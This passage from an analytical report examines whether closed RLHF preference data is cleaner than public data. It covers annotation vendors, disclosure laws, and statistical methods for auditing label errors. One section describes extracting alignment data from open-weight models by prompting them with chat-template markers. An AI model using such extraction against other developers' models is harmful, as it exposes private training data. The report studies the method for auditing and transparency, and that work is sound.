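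Bad working conditions are also weak evidence that closed data is worse than public data, because vendors such as Scale AI supply both kinds, and largely the same workers may label them.

### Who checks the work

*Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, describes how the platform Outlier produced mathematics data. circe trains language models, and a friend called R wrote questions for Outlier while at university. R gave a model a question and its final answer, and the model tried to work out the reasoning that led from one to the other. R marked and corrected the first wrong line, then the model tried again. The model usually needed three or four corrections. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every question and answer.

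R's account is second-hand and concerns one worker, but it shows the incentives clearly. The worker earned nothing for a question the model solved too quickly. This is a sensible way to buy difficult questions, but it could also reward faulty ones, because a model can't reach a wrong answer key through valid reasoning. Reviewers would have to catch these mistakes, and Outlier paid $25 an hour for reviewing, compared with $50 for writing questions. They may still have caught nearly all of them, but the lower pay gave them less reason to review carefully.

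Review can also introduce errors. Another former Outlier worker, a specialist in business, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a non-specialist had marked down their answer. Managers often discouraged appeals and advised workers to raise their average by doing more good work. If a specialist is right 95% of the time, but a reviewer who is right 80% of the time always makes the final decision, the final decisions are right 80% of the time. A second check improves the data only if the checker is good at catching mistakes or disagreements can be settled reliably.

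Vendors score workers as well as checking their answers, but the scores can be hard to interpret. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas, whose job included rating AI responses, said the company expected 97% accuracy even though its written guidance did not cover the range of responses. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. If GlobalLogic's tasks were as subjective as OpenAI's, workers could reach 97% only by learning to predict the official answer, and the score would measure conformity as much as accuracy. The target would be more reasonable for simple factual questions.

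Deadlines and accuracy targets also give annotators a reason to ask a chatbot for the answer. A buyer who paid for human judgement would then receive a model's judgement, including any biases it has. Agreement rates would not reliably expose this, because two annotators who consult the same chatbot will often agree. Huxiu repeats industry hearsay that some sellers have experts put their names to data that models generated. Sellers would have a motive to do so, since models' labels are much cheaper than people's.

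The data vendor Abaka AI promotes its process of expert labelling, sample audits by subject and automatic error detection in *AI systems are only as reliable as the data behind them*. The article, from the Florida television station WFTV, reads much like an advertisement and gives no figure for how many errors the process finds or how many remain.

Mercor has promoted its selectivity and, according to bianet, says it accepts 1–2% of applicants. Bianet describes an automated video interview that assesses how people speak as well as what they know. But a low acceptance rate partly reflects how many people apply, and hiring experts does not guarantee that they work on their own subjects. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited biology specialists and then given them the same tasks as everyone else.

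Mercor has also grown very quickly. In August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its annualised gross revenue had risen from $760 million to about $2 billion in the four months to June, according to bianet. This growth shows that laboratories want what Mercor sells. It must also make experienced reviewers hard to find, though nobody has published figures on whether quality has suffered.

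Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle legal complaints about employment status, unpaid waiting time, screen monitoring and psychological harm, according to bianet. These are serious complaints about how the company treated workers, but the settlement did not concern the accuracy of their labels.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor confirmed to Fortune that attackers had broken into its systems in spring 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The breach was linked to malicious code that hackers had planted in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI services. An extortion group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and support tickets. Reports that the attackers had also obtained customers' datasets were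 unconfirmed. Mercor said it had acted promptly and that outside investigators were examining the incident, but it did not answer Fortune's specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims.

Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, a company spokesman confirmed in a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. WIRED reported that the pause was indefinite and that other laboratories were reconsidering their work with the vendor, as summarised in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley*. By July, Mercor was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, and Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers.

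None of this coverage shows whether Mercor's data is accurate. Meta's pause followed a security failure, so neither the pause nor the other customers' apparent decision to stay was a judgment of the labels. The breach is slightly more relevant to tampering, since someone who can copy a vendor's records might also be able to alter them, but the reports describe stolen data and do not suggest that anyone changed it.

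The breach drew attention to how much competing laboratories depend on the same supplier. If they hire from the same pool of annotators, differences in the quality of their data must come largely from their instructions, their choice of tasks and their own checking. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta and other laboratories were most alarmed by the possible exposure of their selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies. Outsiders would need the labelling protocols to identify label errors, but laboratories that regard them as trade secrets are unlikely to publish them voluntarily.

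## What outsiders can learn now from disclosures and from models

Laboratories may keep their labelling protocols private, but the European Union and California now require them to publish summaries of their training data. People who have a model's weights can also get it to reproduce some of its alignment data, even if the developer has published none. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these sources about what closed datasets contain, but very little about how many of the labels are wrong.

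### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers who offer a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to cover models they released before the duty began. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

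The Commission states that the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment. A developer therefore can't leave out its preference data, but can describe most of it very briefly.

| Kind of alignment data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Labels or answers it commissioned from people | A narrative description |
| Private datasets from other third parties | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description of their content and languages |
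| Answers or feedback from AI models | The model's name if it is on the market, otherwise information about it |
| Users' conversations with its models | That it used them, and a general description of the products they came from |
| Public datasets | Names and links for "large" ones, and a general description of the rest |

A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the developer used. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. Even at 1,000 tokens per pair, HH-RLHF would total only about 170 million, so a developer could use it without naming it.

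Developers also report how much text they used in total, but only as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could buy ten times as much preference data and still report the same range.

Developers must describe how they removed illegal content from their data. The Commission excluded "data selection practices" intended to make a model more capable, and it wanted to keep developers' curation methods confidential. A developer could use the optional comment boxes to report agreement rates or label errors, but none of the sections on data sources requires either. This design is reasonable for a document meant mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, but it isn't much use for comparing label quality.

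### California's law and xAI's challenge

California enacted a similar law, AB 2013, in September 2024 and gave developers until 1 January 2026 to comply, according to *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law applies to generative AI systems released in 2022 or later that are publicly available to Californians. The National Law Review notes that it requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets.

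Conventus Law, a legal news site, advises developers to record each dataset's source, ownership, type, volume, collection dates, and collection and processing methods. It also advises them to record the dataset's intellectual-property status and any personal information or synthetic data it contains. Processing methods are the closest item to label quality, since a developer might mention that it filtered its preference data. But readers still wouldn't know how many errors remained, as with Meta's statements about cleaning.

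xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in late 2025 on constitutional grounds. It argued that the law would "eviscerate" protection for trade secrets and that developers spend significant time and money to find high-quality data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) reported.

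The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of greater transparency in July 2026 (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)).

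xAI's argument is some evidence that it considers its data valuable, though not that the labels are accurate, and a company asking a court to protect its secrets has every reason to stress their worth.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. Twenty of the indicators concern training data. They include whether a company names its five largest sources of new human-generated data, publishes its instructions for producing that data, and describes how it pays the workers.

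The indicator on instructions is the most relevant to label errors, but none of the 20 indicators covers error rates or annotator agreement, so a company could get full marks without publishing either.

The 20 data indicators belong to a group of 34 called "upstream", which also covers computing power, training methods and costs. Companies scored an average of 9.2 out of 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored 3 or less, and Mistral and Midjourney scored 0. The only upstream fact that a large majority of companies disclosed was who provides their computing power. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that xAI and Midjourney share no information about the data behind their models.

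IBM earned all 34 points. Without IBM, the average would drop considerably, to about 7. A commercial developer can evidently disclose far more than the leading laboratories do, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure. A company with full marks may still have withheld some information, because the researchers generally gave a point for clearly explaining why a contract prevented disclosure.

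The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop may not mean that companies became less transparent, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers had made some of the older ones stricter. They also scored models from before California's law took effect, so the same companies may have published more since then.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. So when a model trained on closed data scores well, outsiders usually don't have even the developer's own figure for how much any test questions in the training data raised the score.

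### HH-RLHF as a summary would describe it

Suppose Anthropic had kept HH-RLHF private and published a summary of it. In a fairly detailed summary, Anthropic might report that paid crowdworkers made about 169,000 English-language comparisons of model answers, covering both helpfulness and red-teaming. It might add that it left out comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference.

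This summary would be true and would probably satisfy a regulator. But nobody could learn from it that most of the preferred "harmless" answers were harmful or useless, or that other readers reversed a quarter of the labels in a sample, because it would also fit a dataset with no label errors.

Summaries can still help outsiders decide what to look for. If a developer discloses that a named model supplied its preference labels, researchers can test that model for biases, such as a preference for long answers. If people supplied the labels, careless mistakes are more likely. A summary could also show that a closed dataset is not entirely the company's own work but includes public data or another model's answers.

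### Recovering examples from released weights

Wan and colleagues found that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed relatively little even though all three release their models' weights. But the weights hold some information about the training data.

Special markers show an assistant model where the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. Developers typically introduce these markers after pre-training, so the model comes to associate them with alignment data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this association in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote a user's question and then an answer. In their largest test, they collected a million such texts.

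To find out whether the texts came from the alignment data, the researchers needed a model with public data. They chose OLMo 2, whose instruction dataset has about 939,000 examples. For each text, they searched the dataset for the example closest in meaning. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each pair of texts gets a similarity score, and a score of 1 means the lists are identical. After reading examples at various scores, the researchers counted anything above 0.95 as a match.

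| Score | Text from the model | Closest training record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Price of saris after discounts of 10% and 5% | The same question with different answer options |
| 0.95, a match | Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister |
| 0.94, not a match | Friends share a pizza with 16 slices | Friends share a pizza with 24 slices |
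| 0.90 | A student rents a car for a week and pays by the mile | A photographer rents a car for six days and scratches it |

Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing the texts character by character would have missed at least nine in ten of these matches. In the conference summary of *Extracting alignment data in open models*, this becomes the more dramatic claim that models leak at least ten times more training data than previously believed. Much of the increase comes from the broader definition of a match, which makes sense for a competitor who wants useful training examples, since Emily's exact height hardly matters for that purpose, but an auditor looking for errors needs the exact record.

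The researchers show how much of the dataset they recovered as a graph rather than a single percentage, and report that the model had memorised some records much better than others. In a smaller test of 1,000 texts, the average best score was 0.892, so a typical text was about as close to its nearest record as the two car-rental problems are to each other.

The texts were still useful for training. Barbero and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of them, after some filtering with Google's Gemini 2.5, and compared it with one trained on the original data. The model trained on the extracted texts averaged 49.7 over eight benchmarks, and the one trained on the originals averaged 50.9. Most of the gap came from following exact instructions, where the score fell from 66.2 to 50.3, while the score for school mathematics rose from 73.8 to 78.5. A competitor could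 therefore get much of a dataset's training benefit without learning how many errors it contained.

If a model repeats its alignment data, a public dataset of its answers may also contain some of that data. SlimOrca, with its half-million GPT-4 answers, might include passages close to OpenAI's private examples. The overlap could also be small, because GPT-4 was answering set questions rather than inventing its own, and Barbero and colleagues tested only open models. Companies that offer a model only through their own service control the markers, so the method doesn't directly apply to them. The researchers think users might be able to imitate the markers, but did not test this.

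The later paper *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studies extraction from models that fill in missing words instead of always writing from left to right. Because the original training data of existing diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, was not available to check against, the researchers trained their own on known data and then tried to extract it. In one version they trained on prompts paired with responses, partly to test whether someone who has a response can recover the private prompt behind it.

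### Why recovered examples are a poor sample

The matching step requires a copy of the dataset, so an outsider trying this on a truly closed dataset couldn't tell a remembered record from an invented one. Barbero and colleagues also prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It produced a question about a Python error and a worked solution to a problem with nested square roots. Both look like plausible training examples, but the researchers couldn't confirm that either came from the training data.

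Outsiders could compare such texts with public datasets, which might reveal that a developer had used one without disclosing it. They would have to rule out coincidence, since the same textbook problems appear in many places.

Even if outsiders could recognise real records perfectly, the ones they recovered would not be representative. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was more likely to have memorised a record if similar ones appeared earlier in its training. Records that occur in many versions, such as variations on the same reasoning problem, also seemed easier to recover. An unusual question that an expert wrote once is probably much harder to recover and may also be more likely to contain an error.

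Recovered records can understate a dataset's error rate. Suppose 90% of a dataset consists of routine questions, 2% of which have faulty answers, and 10% consists of unusual expert questions, 30% of which have faulty answers. The overall error rate is 4.8%. If someone recovers half of the routine questions but only 5% of the expert ones, the error rate among the recovered records is about 2.3%. Recovering more records wouldn't fix this unless the extra ones included many more expert questions.

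The model may also introduce errors. In the question about saris, the list price is 400 rupees, and discounts of 10% and 5% reduce it to 342. The training record gives the correct answer, but in the model's version the explanation reaches 324 and the chosen option is 338. The pair scored 0.98, well above the threshold, so an auditor who mistook the recovered text for the original would report an error that the dataset doesn't contain.

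The opposite can happen too, especially with problems used in reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues applied their method to Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on problems with stored answers. The model reproduced some training questions word for word. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to write the questions.

After each question, the model wrote its own reasoning and answer. If the stored answer was wrong, the checker would have penalised every correct solution during training, but the model might still solve the problem correctly when it later repeated the question. An outsider would then see a sound question with a correct answer and have no reason to suspect the stored one.

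### Looking for annotators' preferences

Preference labels are harder to recover than instruction data. OLMo 2's training included about 378,000 preference examples, but Barbero and colleagues concentrated on the instruction data. If a model did repeat a preferred answer, the text would not include the rejected one. Someone who recovered only the Earth's-shadow answer to the question about the Moon's phases could see that it was wrong, but could not tell whether the annotator had rejected a correct answer or a worse one.

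Outsiders can also look for more general traces of the data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that further training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and that simple tools can reveal the subject. This might help an outsider discover that a developer had trained a model heavily on, say, contract law. It would not show whether lawyers had labelled the contracts correctly, and the traces may be harder to read in an assistant trained on many subjects at once.

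A reward model should reveal more about the annotators, because developers train it to predict the annotators' choices. Someone with access to one could write pairs of answers that differ in a single respect, such as length, and compare the scores. If the reward model consistently gave a higher score to the longer of two equally good answers, the annotators may have had the same bias. But the longer answers in the training data might have been better, or the bias might have come from the base model. A developer can also release the assistant but keep its reward model private.

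This kind of probing could find biases that many annotators share, but it would be much worse at finding random mistakes. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, and 80 choose A. A reward model that fits these labels exactly gives A an 80% chance of being preferred. The other 20 annotators may have clicked carelessly or sincerely preferred B. The labels are the same in both cases, so the trained model would be the same too, and no test of that model could show which had happened.

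The assistant's behaviour is ambiguous for similar reasons. Any user of InstructGPT could have noticed its excessive hedging, but an outsider who hadn't seen OpenAI's instructions to annotators might have blamed careless labelling.

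## How to measure whether one dataset is cleaner than another

A developer can have people judge a sample of its records again to separate careless labels from sincere ones, which testing a model can't do. If it does exactly the same with a public dataset, it can compare the two. The work would take about a month and cost much less than a typical data contract.

### Deciding what counts as an error

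The developer should write down its definition of an error before anyone sees the sample. Otherwise it could choose, even unintentionally, a definition that makes its own data look better.

Reviewers would need each dataset's instructions to identify label errors, but those instructions would often reveal which dataset a pair came from. For example, a reviewer told to pick the more harmful answer might guess that the pair came from HH-RLHF.

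One solution is to check the labels in two stages. First, reviewers label pairs from both datasets under one set of instructions. Then, where their label conflicts with the recorded one, someone else checks the recorded label against the dataset's own instructions. The first stage shows how often each dataset departs from the shared standard, and the second shows how many of those departures are label errors.

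The common instructions can be specific. For their public reward-model data, Liu and colleagues recorded each pair's task category, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user wanted, and a guideline for judging that pair. For the question about the Moon's phases, the guideline might be to give a wrong explanation more weight than a friendlier tone. The objectivity rating also helps later, because a reversed label on a factual question is better evidence of a mistake than one on a question of taste.

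### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the records the developer trained on, not from batches it discarded. It should also be random within each kind of task, because a difference in the mix of tasks can reverse the result.

Suppose 30% of the mathematics labels and 10% of the chat labels in the closed dataset are wrong, compared with 32% and 12% in the public dataset. The closed dataset is slightly cleaner on both tasks. But if mathematics makes up 60% of the closed dataset and 10% of the public one, the overall error rates are 22% and 14%, and the public dataset looks much cleaner. With an equal mix of the two tasks, the rates would be 20% and 22%. The developer should therefore report the error rate for each task, along with a total for a common mix.

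Labels by the same annotator also tend to share mistakes, so ten of them provide less information than ten labels by different people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers to calculate its margins of error. A developer could resample whole annotators. If each annotator contributed ten pairs and their errors were even slightly correlated (0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical), the sample would have to be 45% larger to be as precise as one with uncorrelated errors.

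### Reviewing without seeing the source

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that a developer could copy to check labels, in this case labels saying whether a text was factually consistent with its source. Two experts judged the examples independently and in shuffled order, without seeing the original labels or the ones that language models had suggested. They agreed on 75.7% of 222 examples before discussing their differences and on 93.2% afterward.

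For preference data, the developer would also need to shuffle the order of the two answers and remove model names, dates and distinctive formatting. Reviewers might still recognise the closed data because its answers come from newer models. The developer can test for this by asking reviewers to guess which dataset each pair came from. If they are right much more than half the time, the review wasn't really blind.

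Reviewers should be able to choose either answer, call a tie, reject both answers or reject the prompt. They should also see some pairs twice, so that the developer can identify people who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

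The developer should measure disagreement before the reviewers discuss their verdicts. After the discussion, it can sort the pairs as follows.

| Final verdict | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers prefer the rejected answer, and the label breaks the dataset's instructions | Label error |
| Reviewers prefer the rejected answer, but the label follows the dataset's instructions | Difference in instructions |
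| Reviewers are still split, or call a tie | Disagreement |
| Both answers are bad, or the prompt makes no sense | Bad item |

The choice between Legoland and craft beer would count as disagreement, and the pair in which both answers help a burglar would count as a bad item.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, combines these categories. Online workers checked suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets. Five workers saw each item, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three of them supported it. In a set of film reviews, 725 labels were errors by this rule. Most workers agreed on a replacement label for only 173 of these, and no answer had a majority for the other 552.

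The quality of the reviewers matters as well. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, suspected that some of those workers had barely read the texts, so they repeated the check with stricter safeguards. Of the same 1,000 suspicious labels on Amazon reviews, the first group had called 73% errors and the second called 51% errors, but both groups called only 404 of the labels errors. A developer that gives its own data to specialists and the public data to cheaper workers would therefore learn very little from the comparison.

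### How many pairs to review

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong in one dataset and 15% in the other. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If reviewers never make mistakes, the number of pairs it needs from each dataset is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. The formula gives about 900 pairs from each dataset. Detecting a difference between 20% and 10% would take only about 200, while detecting one between 20% and 18% would take about 6,000. Results for single tasks are much less precise, since with 225 pairs per task from each dataset, the developer could reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more.

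### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers do make mistakes, and these distort the error rate in a predictable way. Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that they catch, and specificity is the share of good labels that they leave alone. If the developer knows both, it can correct the apparent error rate:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong labels but also flag 10% of good ones, and the apparent error rate is 25%. The true rate is then (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 21%. In a sample of 1,000 labels, about 214 would be wrong, and reviewers would catch 171 of them. They would also flag 79 of the 786 good labels, for a total of 250 flagged labels.

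The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and estimates their accuracy by comparing their verdicts with human ones. A developer could estimate human reviewers' accuracy in the same way, by giving a random part of the sample to specialists who have plenty of time, search engines and the ability to run code. The correction depends on how accurate these specialists are, and the history of FrontierMath suggests that even experts can miss many errors.

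The second check also has to be fairly large. With 900 pairs and an apparent rate of 25%, the margin of error on the corrected rate would be about four percentage points if the developer knew the reviewers' accuracy exactly. With Lee and colleagues' method, the margin would be about six points if specialists rechecked 400 of the pairs, and about ten if they rechecked only 100.

Measuring the reviewers' accuracy once and applying it to both datasets can make the dirtier one look cleaner. Lee and colleagues show that this works if a reviewer's chance of being right depends only on whether the item is really correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this reuse with AI judges that marked two models' answers to biology questions. One model was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but using the same correction for both models made it appear 33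 points less accurate with one judge and 22 points less accurate with another.

The same thing could happen to datasets. In each case below, 20% of labels are wrong, and the developer assumes reviewers catch 80% of errors and flag 10% of correct labels as wrong.

| Dataset | Errors caught | Good labels flagged | Apparent rate | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the developer assumes | 80% | 10% | 24% | 20% |
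| Harder questions | 50% | 10% | 18% | 11% |
| More questions of taste | 80% | 20% | 32% | 31% |
| Reviewer shares the annotators' mistakes | 40% | 5% | 12% | 3% |

Closed datasets probably contain more of the hard questions that developers pay experts to write. If so, they could look cleaner than public data only because reviewers miss more of their errors. The developer therefore needs specialists to check each dataset separately, and preferably each main task within it.

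Fiedler got better results from a method that starts with the error rate in the rechecked items and adjusts it using the other reviews. In the biology test, this method identified the more accurate model but overestimated its lead, putting it at 13–15 points when it was 4.8. No formula can fully correct for very unreliable reviewers.

Imperfect reviewers also make the sample of 900 too small. At 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, true error rates of 20% and 15% would appear as 24% and 20.5%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 2,200 pairs from each dataset, before allowing for uncertainty about the reviewers' accuracy.

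Having three people review each pair and taking the majority view would help. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would catch about 90% of errors and flag about 3% of good labels, so about 1,200 pairs from each dataset would be enough. At ten minutes each, the 7,200 reviews would take eight people a month and cost $60,000 at $50 an hour, plus the cost of the specialists. Pairs involving code or advanced mathematics would take longer to review.

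### Finding errors automatically

Automatic methods can search an entire dataset for likely errors. The best known is confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to find their suspicious labels. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) used it in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*. They split a dataset into four parts, trained a model on three, and had it predict the labels in the fourth, repeating this until every record had a prediction from a model that had not trained on it. The method then calculates how confident the model usually is when it predicts each label. It flags a record if the model's confidence in a different label is above the usual level for that label.

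For preference data, the two labels would be "first answer" and "second answer". If the model usually gives the recorded choice a 65% probability, the method would flag pairs in which the model gives the rejected answer more than 65%.

Chong and colleagues used a simpler method. They ranked records by the probability a language model assigned to the recorded label and checked the least probable first. This worked better than confident learning on their data. They also found that human mistakes resemble correct labels much more closely than randomly reversed labels do, so a developer that tests its search method by reversing labels at random will probably overestimate how many real errors the method can find.

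Developers can also have several reward models vote on suspect pairs, as *Clean First, Align Later* did with six. Voting reduces the effect of any one model's random mistakes, but it won't remove a bias that all the models learned from similar data. An AI judge can also follow written instructions and explain its decisions. Nahum and colleagues combined the judgments of four language models, each given several prompts. When the combined models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the experts agreed over two-thirds of the time.

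None of these methods gives an error rate by itself. Shevchenko and Bruches applied confident learning to three Russian text datasets, and it flagged between 3.75% and 35.47% of the records. A second method flagged only 10.95% of the dataset with the highest figure. That dataset was the smallest, and their model performed poorly on it, so some of the flags may reflect the model's mistakes.

Automated estimates for preference data vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists noise rates of 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer and 38.97% for HH-RLHF. In the 2026 audit, an AI judge found 14.9–18.4% of random pairs faulty, less than half the HH-RLHF figure. A developer would need to compare such figures with human verdicts on random samples before using them to rank datasets.

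A dataset may still contain errors even if an AI judge finds none. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges that monitor transaction agents, points out that a reported error rate of 0% doesn't limit how high the true rate could be unless someone has independently measured how many errors the judge misses.

To estimate a dataset's error rate, the developer has to review random samples of both the flagged records and the rest. Suppose a method flags 5,000 of 100,000 records, and reviewers find errors in 40% of the flagged sample and 10% of the other. The dataset then contains about 2,000 errors among the flagged records and 9,500 among the rest, for an error rate of about 11.5%. Someone who looked only at the flagged records might report 40%, or divide 2,000 by 100,000 and report 2%.

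In this example, knowing which records the method flagged would reduce the number of reviews needed by only about 5%. Search methods are more useful for repairing a dataset than for measuring it.

### When an AI judge favours one dataset

An AI judge may have trained on the data it is checking, or on the output of the model that labelled it. Its mistakes would then resemble the annotators', so it would miss many of the annotators' errors, as in the last row of the table above.

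In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a related bias in judges that compare models. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 write answers to the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other. Li and colleagues measured how much more often a judge chose the copy trained on its own answers, relative to the average for the two judges in each comparison. For example, if a copy won 60% of the time when judged by the model that wrote its training answers and 40% when judged by the model that wrote its rival's, it would score 20%, because 60% is one-fifth higher than the 50% average.

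The average bias between GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% for one of the smaller models and 27.9% for the other, while between GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. So related judges can be very biased, but it is hard to predict which ones will be. Li and colleagues tested judgements of trained models, so the effect on judgements of datasets could be larger or smaller.

This bias could favour either the closed or the public data. A developer that checks its data with its own assistant is using a model trained on those labels. An outside judge may be too lenient towards the public data because it was trained on popular public datasets or comes from the same family as the GPT-4 models that labelled UltraFeedback. Using judges from several companies helps somewhat, but the developer still needs to measure each judge's accuracy on each dataset against human verdicts.

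### Exchanging datasets

The second test is to train the same models on each dataset, as Shen and colleagues did with four public ones. It can detect advantages that a label audit misses, such as better prompts or wider coverage, but it needs a neutral test set.

To build a shared test, the developer would collect prompts that neither dataset contains, have unrelated models answer them, and have blind reviewers label pairs of the answers. The developer would then train one reward model on each dataset, using equal numbers of pairs, and compare the two models' accuracy on the test. Because both models judge the same pairs, only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to compare them. If these make up 15% of the test, about 1,300 pairs are enough to detect a three-point difference in accuracy. Two separate tests would need about 3,400 pairs each.

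Training results also vary by chance, so the developer should repeat the training several times. If the datasets were equally good, all five models trained on one would beat all five trained on the other less than 1% of the time. The developer should also train on smaller portions of each dataset. Shen and colleagues recommend that the makers of new datasets report how much more a model improves when trained on the whole dataset than on 10–25% of it. A small difference would suggest that a closed dataset's size adds little.

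At least one of the base models should come from another company, so the developer can tell whether a dataset's advantage is general or comes from being on-policy. Once the reward models show a clear difference, the developer can repeat the test with full assistants and have people compare their answers.

The audit and the exchange may give different answers, because reward models tolerate many random errors. Together, they could support several different claims.

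| Audit | Exchange | What the results would support |
|---|---|---|
| Closed data has fewer label errors | No clear difference | The closed labels are cleaner, but this has little effect on training |
| No clear difference | Closed data wins on every base model | The closed data is better overall, perhaps because of its prompts, answers or coverage |
| No clear difference | Closed data wins only on the developer's own models | The developer's data is better for its own models |
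| Closed data has fewer label errors | Closed data wins on every base model | The closed data is both cleaner and more useful |

To test whether the best closed data is better than the best public data, the developer has to compare against a strong public dataset, such as HelpSteer3.

Testing whether closed data is better on average requires many more datasets. Suppose the average closed dataset has an error rate five percentage points lower than the average public one, and error rates within each group have a standard deviation of eight points. Detecting that difference would take about 40 randomly chosen datasets of each kind. A single developer can't do this by auditing its own data, however carefully.

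### A one-page quality report

Datasheets and data cards are standard forms for documenting datasets. A datasheet records why people made a dataset, what it contains and how they collected it, and a data card is a shorter summary of the same kind. A developer could include error rates in either, but could also fill one in with general descriptions, so a quality report should require specific figures. Here are invented figures for a closed dataset and a public one.

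| | Closed dataset | Public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs used in training | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs reviewed, three people each | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Pairs rechecked by specialists | 400 | 400 |
| Errors that reviewers caught | 90% | 90% |
| Good labels that reviewers flagged | 3% | 5% |
| Apparent label errors | 16% | 21% |
| Corrected label errors, with 95% interval | 15% (12–18%) | 19% (15–23%) |
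| Disagreement | 22% | 19% |
| Bad prompts or answers | 6% | 9% |

Below the table, the developer would define an error and report the reviewers' qualifications, their time limits, and how often they correctly guessed the source of a pair. It would also list the error rates for each main task and the results of any exchange. If it used AI judges, it would name them and say whether they were trained on either dataset. Fiedler's checklist for studies that use AI judges also recommends explaining what the margins of error cover and making weaker claims when the judges are unreliable.

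In this example, the closed dataset's label error rate is about four percentage points lower than the public dataset's. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about one point in favour of the public dataset to nine points in favour of the closed one. The developer could say that its data is probably cleaner, but not that it has shown this. It would need a larger sample to settle the question.

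The report would reveal no prompts or answers and little about the labelling instructions, so a developer should lose much less by publishing it than by publishing the data. Readers would still have to trust that the developer had drawn the sample at random and reported every result.

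## How closed data could be checked without publishing it

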